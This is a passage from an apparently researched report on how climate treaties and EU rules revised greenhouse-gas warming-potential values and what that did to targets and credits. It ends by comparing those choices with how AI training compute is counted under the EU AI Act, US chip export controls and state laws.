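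Paragraph 17 requires countries to recalculate their emissions for all years, including the base year, for the second commitment period. It appears under the heading for new inventory guidelines, so the parties did not write it for GWPs alone, but it keeps emissions comparable across years when either the guidelines or the GWPs change. The invented country from the first section emitted 910 million tonnes in its base year under the SAR values and 950 million under AR4. If it kept the SAR figure for its base year and applied AR4 only to later years, its emissions would appear to rise by 4.4 percent even if the amount of each gas it emitted had not changed.

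In Durban, the parties adopted the AR4 values before they had adopted targets for the second period. A companion decision, 1/CMP.7, left open whether the period would end in 2017 or 2020 and invited countries to submit their numerical targets by 1 May 2012. The parties adopted those targets in Doha in December 2012. Governments therefore knew the exchange rates when they fixed their limits, and the revision met the condition in Article 5.3.

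Their choice was partly constrained, because many had already announced pledges for 2020. The European Union, for example, had pledged to cut emissions by 20 percent from 1990 levels, or by 30 percent if others made comparable efforts. Governments still had nearly a year to check what such a percentage meant in AR4 values before turning it into a legal target.

The Doha Amendment to the Protocol, which set the targets for the second period, did not enter into force until 31 December 2020, the last day of that period, because too few countries had ratified it for it to take effect sooner. Countries still applied the AR4 values from the start. January 2013 in the table is therefore the date from which the accounts had to use the values, although the targets were not yet binding under international law.

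In Decision 4/CMP.7, the parties also asked the SBSTA to start assessing other metrics by 2015, with a view to a third commitment period. According to the UNFCCC overview, the SBSTA put the assessment off in 2016 and agreed to resume it only if the parties began to consider such a period. Because the parties had tied the review to a new round of Kyoto targets and have not adopted one, it lapsed.

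The end of the Kyoto periods also meant that the board of the Clean Development Mechanism, the Protocol's scheme for crediting emission cuts in developing countries, had to decide which values would apply to cuts made after 2020. According to a notice on the mechanism's UNFCCC website, the board chose the lowest 100-year value for each gas from the IPCC assessment reports. Among the three reports compared in the notice (SAR, AR4 and AR5), the lowest values are 21 for methane, from SAR, and 265 for nitrous oxide, from AR5. The board therefore adopted the kind of mixed set that the parties had avoided in 2011. Taking the lowest values is at least cautious, because it keeps the scheme from awarding extra credits based on a higher GWP.

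### Separate decisions for reporting

Decisions under the Kyoto Protocol bind only its parties. The United States never ratified the Protocol but, like all developed countries, reports its emissions every year under the Convention. The Conference of the Parties therefore had to adopt separate decisions to require the new values in those reports.

The Conference of the Parties began revising its reporting guidelines in Durban with decision 15/CP.17 and completed the revision two years later in Warsaw with decision 24/CP.19. The Warsaw decision, published in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its nineteenth session* (2014), requires developed countries to use the AR4 values from 2015 "until a further decision" and lists them in an annex. The first inventories under the new guidelines were due on 15 April 2015, but if the UNFCCC secretariat was late in providing the reporting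 software, countries could submit their tables correspondingly late.

The second Kyoto period began in 2013 and the new inventories in 2015, but this two-year gap caused little trouble because an annual inventory covers emissions up to two years before its submission. The 2015 inventories were therefore the first to include 2013, and countries could report the first year of the new period in AR4 values from the start.

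The guidelines attached to 24/CP.19 also require consistency over time. Countries should use the same methods for the base year and every later year, so that a change of method does not look like a change in emissions. When a method changes, they should recalculate the whole series. Where old data are missing, they may fill the gap with approved estimation techniques and must document what they did. Recalculating for new GWPs is easy because it takes only the original tonnage of each gas and its new multiplier, but a country that had kept only its CO2-equivalent totals could not do it.

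Developing countries remained under the 2002 guidelines, which referred to the SAR values. So from 2015 the Convention itself had two official sets of GWPs, one for developed and one for developing countries, and anyone who added up national totals had to convert them to the same GWPs first.

The pledges that countries made outside Kyoto were even less uniform. In decision 2/CP.17, also from Durban, the UNFCCC parties agreed to continue clarifying the assumptions behind developed countries' targets for 2020, including the base year and the GWP values. The parties were trying to establish what each pledge meant after countries had already made it. Delegates had wanted to avoid this uncertainty in 1997.

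### The Paris rules

The Paris Agreement does not have commitment periods like Kyoto's, and NDCs can differ in base year, type of target and end date. The parties still needed common values, or nobody could have compared or added up their reports. Governments left the choice of values to the negotiations on the agreement's detailed rules, which they concluded in Katowice in December 2018.

Decision 18/CMA.1 sets the reporting rules under the Paris Agreement. The UNFCCC's *Common metrics to calculate the carbon dioxide equivalence of greenhouse gases* (2022), a set of SBSTA conclusions, restates paragraph 37 of the decision's annex. Under that paragraph, every party, developed or developing, must report totals using 100-year GWPs from AR5, or from a later IPCC report if the parties agree on one. A party may also report totals in another metric as supplementary information. The first reports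 under these rules were due by 31 December 2024.

Paragraph 37 lets the parties move to AR6 or later values by simple agreement, but they would have to rewrite the rule to replace the 100-year GWP in the main totals, because the paragraph doesn't provide for that change.

Decision 4/CMA.1, from the same conference, covers how parties account for their NDCs, which means showing whether they are meeting them. Parties must use metrics that the IPCC has assessed and follow decision 18/CMA.1. They must also keep their metrics, definitions, data sources and baselines consistent between announcing an NDC and implementing it, and report any change of method openly. These rules are compulsory from a party's second NDC onward and optional for its first.

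The consistency rule takes the place of Article 5.3. Under Kyoto, a revision could not apply to an existing target, whereas under Paris the parties can adopt new values for everyone's reports while NDCs are still running, and each party must keep its own target and accounts consistent. For example, a party that set its NDC in AR4 values must report its total emissions in AR5 values. To judge its progress fairly, it can restate the target in AR5 values or keep a separate AR4 calculation for the target. Kyoto's rule was simpler to check because all parties changed values together at a known date. The Paris rule suits targets that begin and end at different times, since no single changeover date could protect every party from a change partway through its target.

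Paragraph 37 required values "from" AR5, but AR5 has several 100-year values for methane, so parties could have cited the same report and used different exchange rates. In November 2021, three years after Katowice, the parties specified the table in paragraph 25 of decision 5/CMA.3. They chose the AR5 appendix table, which counts climate–carbon feedbacks for carbon dioxide only, and excluded the fossil methane value, so methane counts as 28 whatever its source. The earlier Kyoto decision needed no such clarification because it had named a table and column from the start.

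### Bringing the Convention into line

The Convention's own reporting rules still referred to AR4 for developed countries and to SAR for developing ones. In November 2022 the Conference of the Parties replaced both with decision 7/CP.27, *Common metrics used to calculate the carbon dioxide equivalence* (UNFCCC, advance version). The decision requires all parties to use the AR5 values, again excluding the value for fossil methane, by 31 December 2024. They must consider whether the values need updating when they review the Paris reporting rules, no later than 2028. The environmental law database ECOLEX (2022) lists the decision as active.

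A UNFCCC draft from June 2022 still had the 2024 deadline in brackets, which mark disputed text, and gave no date for a review. Another bracketed phrase would have required any future decision to use 100-year GWPs from a later IPCC report. The UNFCCC text that the SBSTA recommended on 12 November set a firm deadline, included the 2028 review and omitted the phrase about future decisions. The final decision applies "until it adopts a further decision on the matter", so under the Convention the parties can still choose a different metric as well as newer values.

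The SBSTA had recommended the decision so that reporting under the two treaties would be "consistent and synchronized". The parties set 2028 as the review date for both sets of rules, which gives them a chance to keep the two aligned. If they update only one set, countries will again have to prepare two totals.

The IPCC presented its AR6 findings on metrics to the parties at a workshop in Bonn in June 2023. The UNFCCC overview, which ends with that workshop, lists no decision adopting the AR6 values. The SBSTA had already agreed in 2022 to return to the subject at its 66th session, in 2027, so adoption at COP30 in 2025 or COP31 in 2026 would have been ahead of that schedule. If the parties adopt the AR6 values in 2028, they will do so seven years after publication, and compulsory use would probably start later still.

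### The Kigali Amendment puts the values in the treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls substances that damage the ozone layer, handles the same problem differently. In 2016 its parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a family of refrigerants and industrial gases that includes HFC-23. HFCs differ greatly in how much they warm the climate, so the amendment limits their production and consumption in CO2-equivalent, which requires a GWP for each.

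Kyoto's annex lists the gases it covers without GWPs, and the parties adopt the values by decision. The Kigali Amendment lists GWPs beside the gases in a treaty annex. It uses AR4 values, such as 14,800 for HFC-23, although AR5 had come out three years before the amendment. It also gives GWPs for older ozone-depleting gases, because countries' HFC baselines include a share of their past use of those gases.

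The parties can change the printed values through the adjustment procedure in Article 2.9 of the Montreal Protocol. The secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. If the parties try and fail to reach consensus, they can adopt the proposal with two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed countries. The change binds all parties without ratification, including those that voted against it. It takes effect six months after official notification unless the decision sets another date.

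The procedure could in principle bring in a new value about a year after it was proposed, far faster than any change in the table above. But it gives governments less protection. Article 2.9 has no counterpart to Kyoto's rule that new values apply only to later commitments, so an adjustment could change what an existing HFC limit allows unless the parties wrote a safeguard into it, such as a later starting date. A country that stands to lose from a new value can also be outvoted under the Montreal Protocol, whereas it can hold up adoption under the UNFCCC, where governments decide by consensus.

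## What the revisions did to baselines, targets and credits

For a country with a relative target (a limit set as a percentage of a baseline), a rise in methane's GWP increases both the recalculated limit and the country's current emissions. The revision helps the country if the limit rises by more than its emissions, and hurts it if the limit rises by less.

### Who gains from a higher methane value

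A country's margin is its limit minus its current emissions, so a negative margin means that it has exceeded the limit. Suppose the target is a cut of r (0.2 for 20 percent) and methane's GWP rises by d. Each tonne of methane in the baseline then raises the limit by (1 − r) × d, and each tonne the country emits now raises its current emissions by d. Therefore:

change in margin = d × ((1 − r) × baseline methane − current methane)

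Carbon dioxide drops out because its GWP is always 1. The part in brackets is positive only if current methane is below (1 − r) times the baseline amount, so a country gains from the revision only if it has cut methane by more than r. For a country whose target allows growth, r is negative, and the country gains if its methane has grown by less than the target allows.

A hypothetical country emitted 80 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 1 million tonnes of methane in its baseline year and promised a 20 percent cut. It now emits 60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 0.95 million tonnes of methane. The table shows its position in million tonnes of CO2-equivalent.

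| | Methane at 21 | Methane at 28, baseline recalculated | Methane at 28, old limit kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 101 | 108 | 101 |
| Limit | 80.8 | 86.4 | 80.8 |
| Current emissions | 79.95 | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| Margin | 0.85 under | 0.2 over | 5.8 over |

The country has cut carbon dioxide by 25 percent but methane by only 5 percent. If the baseline is recalculated, the formula gives a change of 7 × (0.8 − 0.95), or −1.05 million tonnes, which is enough to move the country from compliance to a narrow breach. If the old limit stays in place, all of the country's current methane counts against it at the higher rate, with no increase in the limit to offset this. The loss is then 7 × 0.95, or 6.65 million tonnes, more than six times as large.

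Recalculating the baseline also lets the country comply under a larger revision. It stays within its limit until methane's value passes 26.7, so it would comply under AR4 (25) and fail only under AR5 (28). With the old limit, it fails once the value passes 21.9. An absolute target, which is a limit set as a fixed number of tonnes, works like the old limit in the right-hand column. Any increase in a GWP makes it stricter unless governments change the number of tonnes.

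When several values change at once, their effects add up, so the formula has one term for each gas. Between AR4 and AR5, methane's value rose by 3 and nitrous oxide's fell by 33, so the revision's effect on one tonne of nitrous oxide offsets its effect on 11 tonnes of methane in a country's total. The rule reverses for nitrous oxide because d is negative. A country that had cut nitrous oxide by more than its target loses, because the tonnes it eliminated now count for less.

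### Europe's two tables of limits

The European Union faced this problem inside its own borders. Its emissions trading scheme covers power stations and large factories. For most other sources, such as transport, buildings, agriculture and waste, each member state has its own limit. These sources account for more than 60 percent of the Union's emissions, according to the European Environment Agency's *Greenhouse gas emissions under the Effort Sharing Legislation, 2005-2024* (2025).

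The limits for 2013–2020 were set as percentage changes from 2005 emissions, and the European Commission converted them into a number of tonnes for each year, called an annual emission allocation. A state's allocation for 2020 was its 2005 emissions from these sources, adjusted by its percentage. For a state that had to cut, the 2013 allocation was its average emissions in 2008–2010, and the allocations for the years between followed a straight line. A state's limit in tonnes therefore depended on the GWPs the Commission used, and in early 2013 the Union was about to change them.

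The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 26 March 2013* (2013) gives every state's allocations in both SAR and AR4 values, calculated from the same emissions data. Ireland, which has large herds of cattle, had a 2013 allocation of 45.2 million tonnes in SAR values and 47.2 million in AR4 values, an increase of 4.6 percent. Germany's rose from 487.1 to 495.7 million tonnes, or 1.8 percent. The increases ranged from 0.8 percent for Luxembourg to 6.6 percent for Cyprus.

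These differences mostly reflect methane's share of each state's emissions. Methane's GWP rose by 19 percent in AR4 and nitrous oxide's fell by 4 percent, so Ireland's overall increase of 4.6 percent suggests that methane made up roughly a quarter of the emissions covered there. In Germany its share was roughly a tenth.

Ireland's reported emissions rose along with its allocation, so the higher allocation did not give it 4.6 percent more room to emit. The change in each allocation between 2013 and 2020 is a better test of whether the limits became easier. Ireland's allocation falls by 17.0 percent in SAR values and 16.9 percent in AR4 values, and Germany's by 10.2 and 10.1 percent, so the change of GWPs made almost no difference to the effort required of either country. The effect was larger in Cyprus, whose allocation falls by 0.7 percent in SAR values but rises by 0.4 percent in AR4 values.

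Mixing the two sets of values would have been far worse. If Ireland's 2013 emissions had equalled its 2008–2010 average, it would have met its limit exactly under either set. But if its emissions had been calculated with AR4 values and its limit with SAR values, it would have exceeded the limit by about 2.1 million tonnes.

To prevent this, the European Commission tied the limits to the reporting rules. Article 2 of the decision replaces the SAR table with the AR4 table from the first year for which states must report in AR4 values. The Commission could not name a year because the EU had not yet adopted the act requiring those reports. Publishing both tables let governments see the new limits in advance and left no room for negotiation when the change came. The European Environment Agency describes the 2013–2020 targets as using AR4 values, so compliance was probably never judged against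 the SAR table.

The states' allocations later had to shrink because some factories and gases were moving from the national limits into the trading scheme. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 31 October 2013* (2013), too, lists the deductions in both sets of values. Ireland's deduction is identical in the two tables, at 334,322 tonnes for 2013, as one would expect if it consists entirely of carbon dioxide. France's is 1.2 percent smaller in AR4 values and Lithuania's 1.9 percent smaller, probably because part of what moved was nitrous oxide from chemical plants.

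### Telling GWP changes from other corrections

The AR4 table now in the decision differs from the one the Commission published in 2013 because states had switched from the IPCC's 1996 guidelines for national inventories to its 2006 guidelines, which changed their emissions figures for past years. The GWPs played no part in this. The Commission's draft amendment, *Commission Decision of XXX amending Decision 2013/162/EU* (Council of the European Union, 2017), reports that the difference in emissions figures exceeded 1 percent for most states. The Commission therefore recalculated the allocations for 2017–2020 with the newer data. It kept the existing allocations for 2013–2016 because governments could no longer change their policies for past years.

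The two effects can be separated because the allocations originally followed a straight line. Extending that line from the unchanged figures for the earlier years gives the AR4 allocation for 2020 before the amendment. The table compares this figure with the SAR allocation and the corrected allocation, in million tonnes of CO2-equivalent.

| State | SAR values | AR4 values, original data | Effect of GWPs | AR4 values, corrected data | Effect of corrections |
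|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 37.5 | 39.3 | +4.8% | 37.9 | −3.4% |
| Germany | 437.6 | 445.9 | +1.9% | 431.1 | −3.3% |
| United Kingdom | 319.8 | 327.3 | +2.4% | 351.1 | +7.3% |
| Romania | 90.1 | 94.9 | +5.3% | 96.3 | +1.5% |
| Cyprus | 5.5 | 5.9 | +7.8% | 4.0 | −33.1% |
| All 28 states | 2,662 | 2,733 | +2.6% | 2,707 | −1.0% |

The new GWPs raised Germany's limit for 2020 by 1.9 percent, and the corrections then lowered it by 3.3 percent. Comparing the SAR table with the current AR4 table shows only the net decrease of 1.5 percent, which could be mistaken for the effect of the new GWPs. For Ireland, the corrections offset most of the increase.

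For the 28 states combined, the GWP revisions changed the total more than the inventory corrections did. For individual states, the corrections were often larger. They were also harder to predict, because they depended on what statisticians found when they re-estimated the tonnage of each gas, whereas a government can calculate the effect of a GWP revision from the tonnages it already has. In Cyprus, the correction reached a third of the total.

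### The move from AR4 to AR5

The EU had to use AR5 values in its reports under the Paris Agreement, but it had said that it would account for its first NDC in AR4 values. It had not yet decided whether to switch its accounting to AR5 when Gores, Schneider and Herold (2019) calculated the effect in *Implementing New GWP Values in the EU*. They wrote this working paper at the Oeko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, with funding from the German environment ministry. It was not externally peer-reviewed.

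The researchers took the emissions of each gas from the European Environment Agency's data, left out land use and forestry, and recalculated the totals with the AR5 values for methane, nitrous oxide and two minor gases. They did not convert HFCs or perfluorocarbons, two large families of gases whose values moved in different directions. The unconverted gases make up no more than 3 percent of emissions in most countries but 14 percent in Malta, so the results for Malta are less reliable.

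Switching from AR4 to AR5 values hardly changed measured emission cuts when the same values were used for both years. The European Union's total emissions fell by 23.5 percent between 1990 and 2017 in AR4 values and by 23.6 percent in AR5 values. No member state's result changed by more than half a percentage point. In most countries, the rise in methane's value and the fall in nitrous oxide's partly cancelled out.

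The effects were larger for the sources under national limits, where methane and nitrous oxide have a bigger share. Bulgaria's emissions from these sources grew by 1.6 percent between 2005 and 2017 in AR4 values, but by only 0.4 percent in AR5 values. The same change of values raised Lithuania's growth from 24.9 to 26.0 percent. For the Union as a whole, emissions from these sources fell by 10.1 or 10.2 percent, depending on the values used.

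Gores and colleagues also tested a mixed approach, in which the 2005 baseline stays in AR4 values and later emissions are in AR5 values. Under this approach, the Union's cut by 2017 shrinks from 10.1 to 9.1 percent. Romania's shrinks from 8.0 to 4.7 percent, the largest change of any state, while Latvia's hardly changes. To meet the 2030 limits, the Union would have to cut a further 20.9 percent of its 2005 emissions instead of 19.9 percent. For the Union, a mismatch between limit and reports has about ten times the effect of a consistent switch, and it makes the limits harder to meet for nearly every state.

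To separate the sources under national limits from those in the trading scheme, the researchers assumed that the trading scheme covers only carbon dioxide. They judged that this would have little effect on the national results because the scheme covers few other gases. That seems right for most states, but for Lithuania, the way the gases are divided determines whether replacing AR4 values with AR5 values raises or lowers emissions. Its 2005 emissions fall by about 0.5 percent under the researchers' assumption, but rise by 1.8 percent in the study's later projections, which assign part of industry's nitrous oxide to the trading scheme.

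Those projections can also be used to test the margin formula on real countries. Gores and colleagues give each state's 2005 emissions and its own forecast for 2030 in both sets of values. Applying the state's 2030 target to the change in its baseline gives the change in its limit. Subtracting the change in its forecast emissions from the change in its limit gives the change in its margin. The figures are in million tonnes of CO2-equivalent.

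| State | Target for 2030 | Change in limit | Change in forecast emissions | Change in margin, baseline recalculated | Change in margin, old limit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | −30% | +0.6 | +0.8 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| France | −37% | +1.9 | +2.2 | −0.3 | −2.2 |
| Germany | −38% | +2.7 | +1.7 | +1.0 | −1.7 |
| Romania | −2% | +3.4 | +2.3 | +1.2 | −2.3 |

(The changes come from unrounded figures.)

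Ireland and France lose slightly even from a consistent switch, because they forecast a smaller cut in methane than their targets require in total emissions. Germany gains because it expects a deep cut in methane. Romania gains because its target requires only a very small cut and it expects its methane to fall by more than that. If the old limits stayed in place, all four would lose, and Romania, which gains the most from a consistent switch, would lose the most. The forecasts date from 2017 and 2018, so the results illustrate the mechanism and are not predictions.

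The same calculation shows how the baseline of an NDC changes. In its first NDC, the EU promised to cut emissions to at least 40 percent below 1990 levels by 2030. The 1990 total for the 28 states is 5,646 million tonnes in AR4 values and 5,690 million in AR5 values, so the limit for 2030 rises from 3,388 to 3,414 million tonnes. The states' forecasts for 2030 exceeded the limit by 437 million tonnes in AR4 values and 430 million in AR5 values. Subtracting the AR4 limit from the AR5 forecast would give a gap of 457 million tonnes. These differences are all much smaller than the gap itself, which depended on policy.

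An ordinary data error can outweigh a change of this size. In the study's table of national forecasts, Estonia's emissions cut between 1990 and 2030 appears to grow by 5.5 percentage points with the AR5 values, more than ten times the change for any other state. The researchers attribute this to a wrong entry in the underlying figures.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2020/2126* (2020) uses the AR5 values for member states' 2021–2030 allocations, so that limits and reported emissions are calculated with the same values in every year. Gores and colleagues had estimated that this would raise the ten-year total of allocations by 1.2 percent, from 22.5 to 22.8 billion tonnes. National changes ranged from almost none in Lithuania to a 4 percent increase in Romania.

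### Credits for destroying methane, HFC-23 and nitrous oxide

Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a project in a developing country earned one credit for each tonne of CO2-equivalent it kept out of the air. Countries with Kyoto targets could buy these credits and count them towards compliance. A project that destroyed a strong greenhouse gas therefore stood to earn more if that gas was given a higher GWP. The next table shows how many credits a project could claim for each tonne of gas, before deductions for the project's own emissions.

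| Gas | Cuts made up to 2012 (SAR) | Cuts made in 2013–2020 (AR4) | Cuts made from 2021, provisional rule | Cuts made from 2021, after transfer to the Paris scheme (AR5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methane | 21 | 25 | 21 | 28 |
| HFC-23 | 11,700 | 14,800 | 11,700 | 12,400 |
| Nitrous oxide | 310 | 298 | 265 | 265 |

The first change took effect while many projects were already running. The CDM Executive Board's *EB 69 Summary* (2012) reports that the board decided in September 2012 to apply the new values to all reductions achieved from 1 January 2013. A landfill project that had been running since 2008 therefore received 21 credits for each tonne of methane it captured in December 2012 and 25 for each tonne it captured in January 2013. Projects destroying HFC-23 could claim 26 percent more credits for the same work, and those destroying nitrous oxide could claim 4 percent fewer.

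Project owners thus had no equivalent of the Kyoto rule that protected a country's target until the end of the commitment period. This difference was reasonable because buyers would use credits from 2013 onwards against targets expressed in AR4 values, and a tonne of methane avoided in a project should count for as much as a tonne avoided in the buyer's own country.

More credits did not necessarily mean more income, as the same summary describes a "crisis of demand" for them. The change did not affect credits already issued for earlier reductions. The mechanism had issued 1.38 billion credits by the end of its 2013 reporting period (UNFCCC, 2013), and most were for reductions in the years when SAR values applied.

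The parties had not said whether the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) could credit reductions made after 2020. The board could not agree on how to treat the applications that kept arriving, and it asked the parties which GWPs to use, as a UNFCCC document records. In the interim, it used the lowest IPCC value for each gas. Based on the list in the CDM Executive Board's *Global warming potential values under the temporary measures*, this rule cut the credits for a tonne of HFC-23 by 21 percent from the 2013–2020 level.

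The board marked every application for these credits as provisional, and project owners had to sign a form accepting that they might never receive any. They also had to recalculate their claims if the parties later chose other values. The parties then decided that the mechanism could not credit reductions made after 2020, as the CDM Executive Board's *Regulatory requirements under temporary measures for post-2020 cases* explains. Projects could apply to move to the Paris Agreement's crediting scheme, the Article 6.4 mechanism, and the board had to reject provisional applications from those that did not move.

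For CDM activities that move to the Article 6.4 mechanism, the AR5 values apply to all their emission reductions since 1 January 2021. The UNFCCC's *Transition of CDM activities to the Article 6.4 mechanism* requires activities that have kept their original calculation method to revise their provisional claims accordingly. A methane project that provisionally claimed 210,000 credits for 10,000 tonnes of methane ends up with 280,000. An HFC-23 project gains 6 percent, and a nitrous oxide project gains nothing because its provisional value already came from AR5.

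The rule also allows for later values if the parties adopt them, so owners know at the time of transfer that a future revision could change their projects' output again.

Credits cause a further problem when the country hosting a project uses different GWPs for its own target. Suppose it tracks its NDC in AR4 values but sells credits calculated in AR5 values. A project that avoids 1,000 tonnes of methane lowers the country's emissions by 25,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent in its own accounts, but earns 28,000 credits. If the country sells them all abroad, it must add 28,000 tonnes back to its accounts so that two countries do not claim the same cut. It ends up 3,000 tonnes worse off than without the project. Gores and colleagues cite such transactions as a reason for the EU to move its NDC to AR5, and add that countries linked to its trading scheme should do the same.

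### Units carried from one period to the next

A country that emitted less than its assigned amount in the first Kyoto period had permits left over. Each permit, called an assigned amount unit, allowed one tonne of CO2-equivalent. The Kyoto rules let countries carry all their unused permits into the next period (Carbon Market Watch, *Doha Decisions on the Kyoto Surplus Explained*, 2013). The UNFCCC's *Options for addressing the surplus and carry-over of Kyoto units* (2011) gives a limit of 2.5 percent for carrying over credits from projects.

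Because GWPs changed between the periods, the same name covered two slightly different units. The UNFCCC accounting rules for the first period define a unit as one tonne of CO2-equivalent calculated with the SAR values, or with any later revision made under Article 5 of the Protocol. A marked-up proposal from the UNFCCC (2012) would have replaced the reference to the SAR values with a reference to the AR4 values for the second period. Neither text sets a rate for converting old units into new ones, and the UNFCCC's illustration of full carry-over transfers 100 percent of the surplus permits to the second period.

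A carried-over unit therefore still covered one tonne of carbon dioxide, but the amount it covered of other gases changed. A project that avoided 1 million tonnes of methane in 2010 earned 21 million credits. In the second period, when each tonne of methane counted as 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide, those credits covered only 840,000 tonnes of methane. Credits from HFC-23 projects covered 21 percent less of that gas than the projects had avoided, and credits from nitrous oxide projects covered 4 percent more.

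The margin formula also shows how the newer values would have changed a country's surplus of permits. The country in the first table of this section was 0.85 million tonnes under its limit with methane at 21. If governments had recalculated its whole first-period account in AR4 values, its margin would have been 0.25 million tonnes. With one-for-one carry-over, it keeps 0.85 million permits for each such year, more than three times what the newer values would give it. A country that had cut methane by more than its target would have had a larger surplus in AR4 values, so one-for-one carry-over leaves it with fewer permits than a recalculation would.

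The parties could have recalculated permits, since each country's inventory lists its emissions by gas. But this would have reopened accounts that governments had treated as settled, and some would have lost permits they had already sold. Carrying permits over one for one avoided this but left a small mismatch between the two periods. At Doha in 2012, the parties focused on the large number of surplus permits and adopted rules to deal with the existing surplus and prevent a new one.

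## The conversion rates already used to count compute

Lawmakers and treaty drafters have already chosen exchange rates for computation, mostly without calling them that, and the rates differ. An 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one under the European Union's AI Act, but half as much under US export controls on AI chips. An older US metric for whole computers counts neither.

### Every operation counts as one

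The EU's 2024 AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Article 51(2) presumes that a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Act defines such an operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, but does not specify how many bits those numbers have.

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models require developers to count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision", which sets a one-to-one exchange rate between operations at different precisions.

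The guidelines describe two ways to estimate the total. One is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved (utilisation). In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used H100 chips for 370,000 chip-hours. At the FP16 peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50 percent utilisation, this comes to about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The FP8 peak is about 1,979 trillion, so the same chip-hours at the same utilisation would count as 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer who trained in FP8 and measured utilisation against the FP8 peak, but entered the FP16 speed, would report half the true number.

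The other method estimates training compute from the size of the model and its training text. For many language models, the total is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 is the sum of two operations per parameter to process each token and four to calculate the adjustments. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens needs about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Because the formula has no term for the number format, anyone who uses it counts operations in all formats at par.

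The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent of the true figure. The choice of exchange rate can change the total by more than that. A run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FP8 operations is over the threshold if each counts as one FP16 operation, but if each counts as half, the total is 6 × 10²⁴, well below it.

Although the guidelines ignore number formats, they in effect give the same arithmetic a weight of one or zero depending on what the developer uses it for. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best 10, the operations used to generate all 100 count. Developers need not count operations that produced publicly accessible synthetic data or that recompute intermediate results to save memory.

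The same rate also affects a relative limit. *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that a company that modifies somebody else's model may become its legal provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose the original took 6 × 10²⁴ operations in FP16 and the modification takes 2.4 × 10²⁴ in FP8. The share is 40 percent if operations in both formats count equally, but 20 percent if FP8 operations count half. If both companies had used the same format, the share would be 40 percent whatever the rate. As with the European emission limits, changing the rate affects a percentage only when the two quantities differ in composition.

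The Commission has separate powers over the threshold and the rate. Article 51(3) requires it to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. It must do this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The one-to-one rate, however, is in the guidelines, which the Commission can amend or withdraw on its own. It could therefore change how much an FP8 operation counts, and so how many models exceed the threshold, without amending the 10²⁵ figure. Guidelines do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which could interpret the Act differently.

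US state laws also count integer and floating-point operations equally. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, had used the same phrase. New York's RAISE Act, in the version the legislature passed in June 2025, refers to "computational operations" and gives integer and floating-point operations as examples.

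California's definition mentions integers, which closes a possible gap, since chips can also multiply whole numbers stored in 8 bits. The EU definition covers only floating-point numbers. The Commission's phrase "all operations" might include integer arithmetic, but a developer could argue otherwise. Amending California's definition requires a new law, although the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027.

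### Weighting operations by bit length

US export controls rate AI chips by Total Processing Performance (TPP). The controls date from October 2022, and a year later the rule in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the original criteria for chips with simpler ones. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform per second at its theoretical peak. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Manufacturers count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2, and the speed on the data sheet is usually 2 × MacTOPS. The bit length is the length of the numbers being multiplied, or of the longer one if they differ.

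The H100 SXM, the standard data-centre version, performs 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulate steps per second in FP16, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824. The table shows the same calculation for two other formats.

| Format | Operations per second (trillions) | Bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 67 | 64 | 4,288 |
| FP16 | 989 | 16 | 15,824 |
| FP8 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |

The FP8 and FP16 ratings differ only by a 0.05 percent rounding difference, because the chip is twice as fast in FP8 but each FP8 operation counts half as much. The exporter must use a chip's highest rating across formats, so the low FP64 rating doesn't affect an H100's status. Chips rated 4,800 or more need a licence for export to China, and the H100's rating is more than three times that.

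A TPP rating thus contains an exchange rate between formats. One FP8 operation counts as half an FP16 operation, and one FP4 operation counts as a quarter. These weights are based on the number of bits, not on experiments measuring how much each operation contributes to training. They have a practical advantage for regulators, because adding a format with half the bits raises a chip's rating only if the chip runs it more than twice as fast.

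TPP also measures only arithmetic. The 2022 criteria had a second condition, based on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, and NVIDIA soon slowed the connections on an older chip and sold that version in China. The 2023 rule dropped that condition for AI chips and relied on TPP and on TPP divided by chip area. A regulator who adds a second measure can catch differences that TPP misses, but also gives manufacturers another number to design around.

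### Counting in reference chips

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues measures hardware in H100-equivalents. They chose this unit because operations per second matter most for training and the H100 is already a common yardstick. One unit is the capacity of one H100 SXM, which is 989 trillion FP16 operations per second, or a TPP of 15,824. They calculate TPP with the American formula, using speeds without sparsity, a technique that lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero and can double the advertised speed.

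The limit of 16 H100-equivalents for unmonitored chips is therefore 15,824 trillion FP16 operations per second, or a TPP of 253,184. (The TPP of a single H100 is also 15,824, because it is 989 multiplied by 16 bits instead of 16 chips.) A cluster's capacity is the sum of its chips' TPPs.

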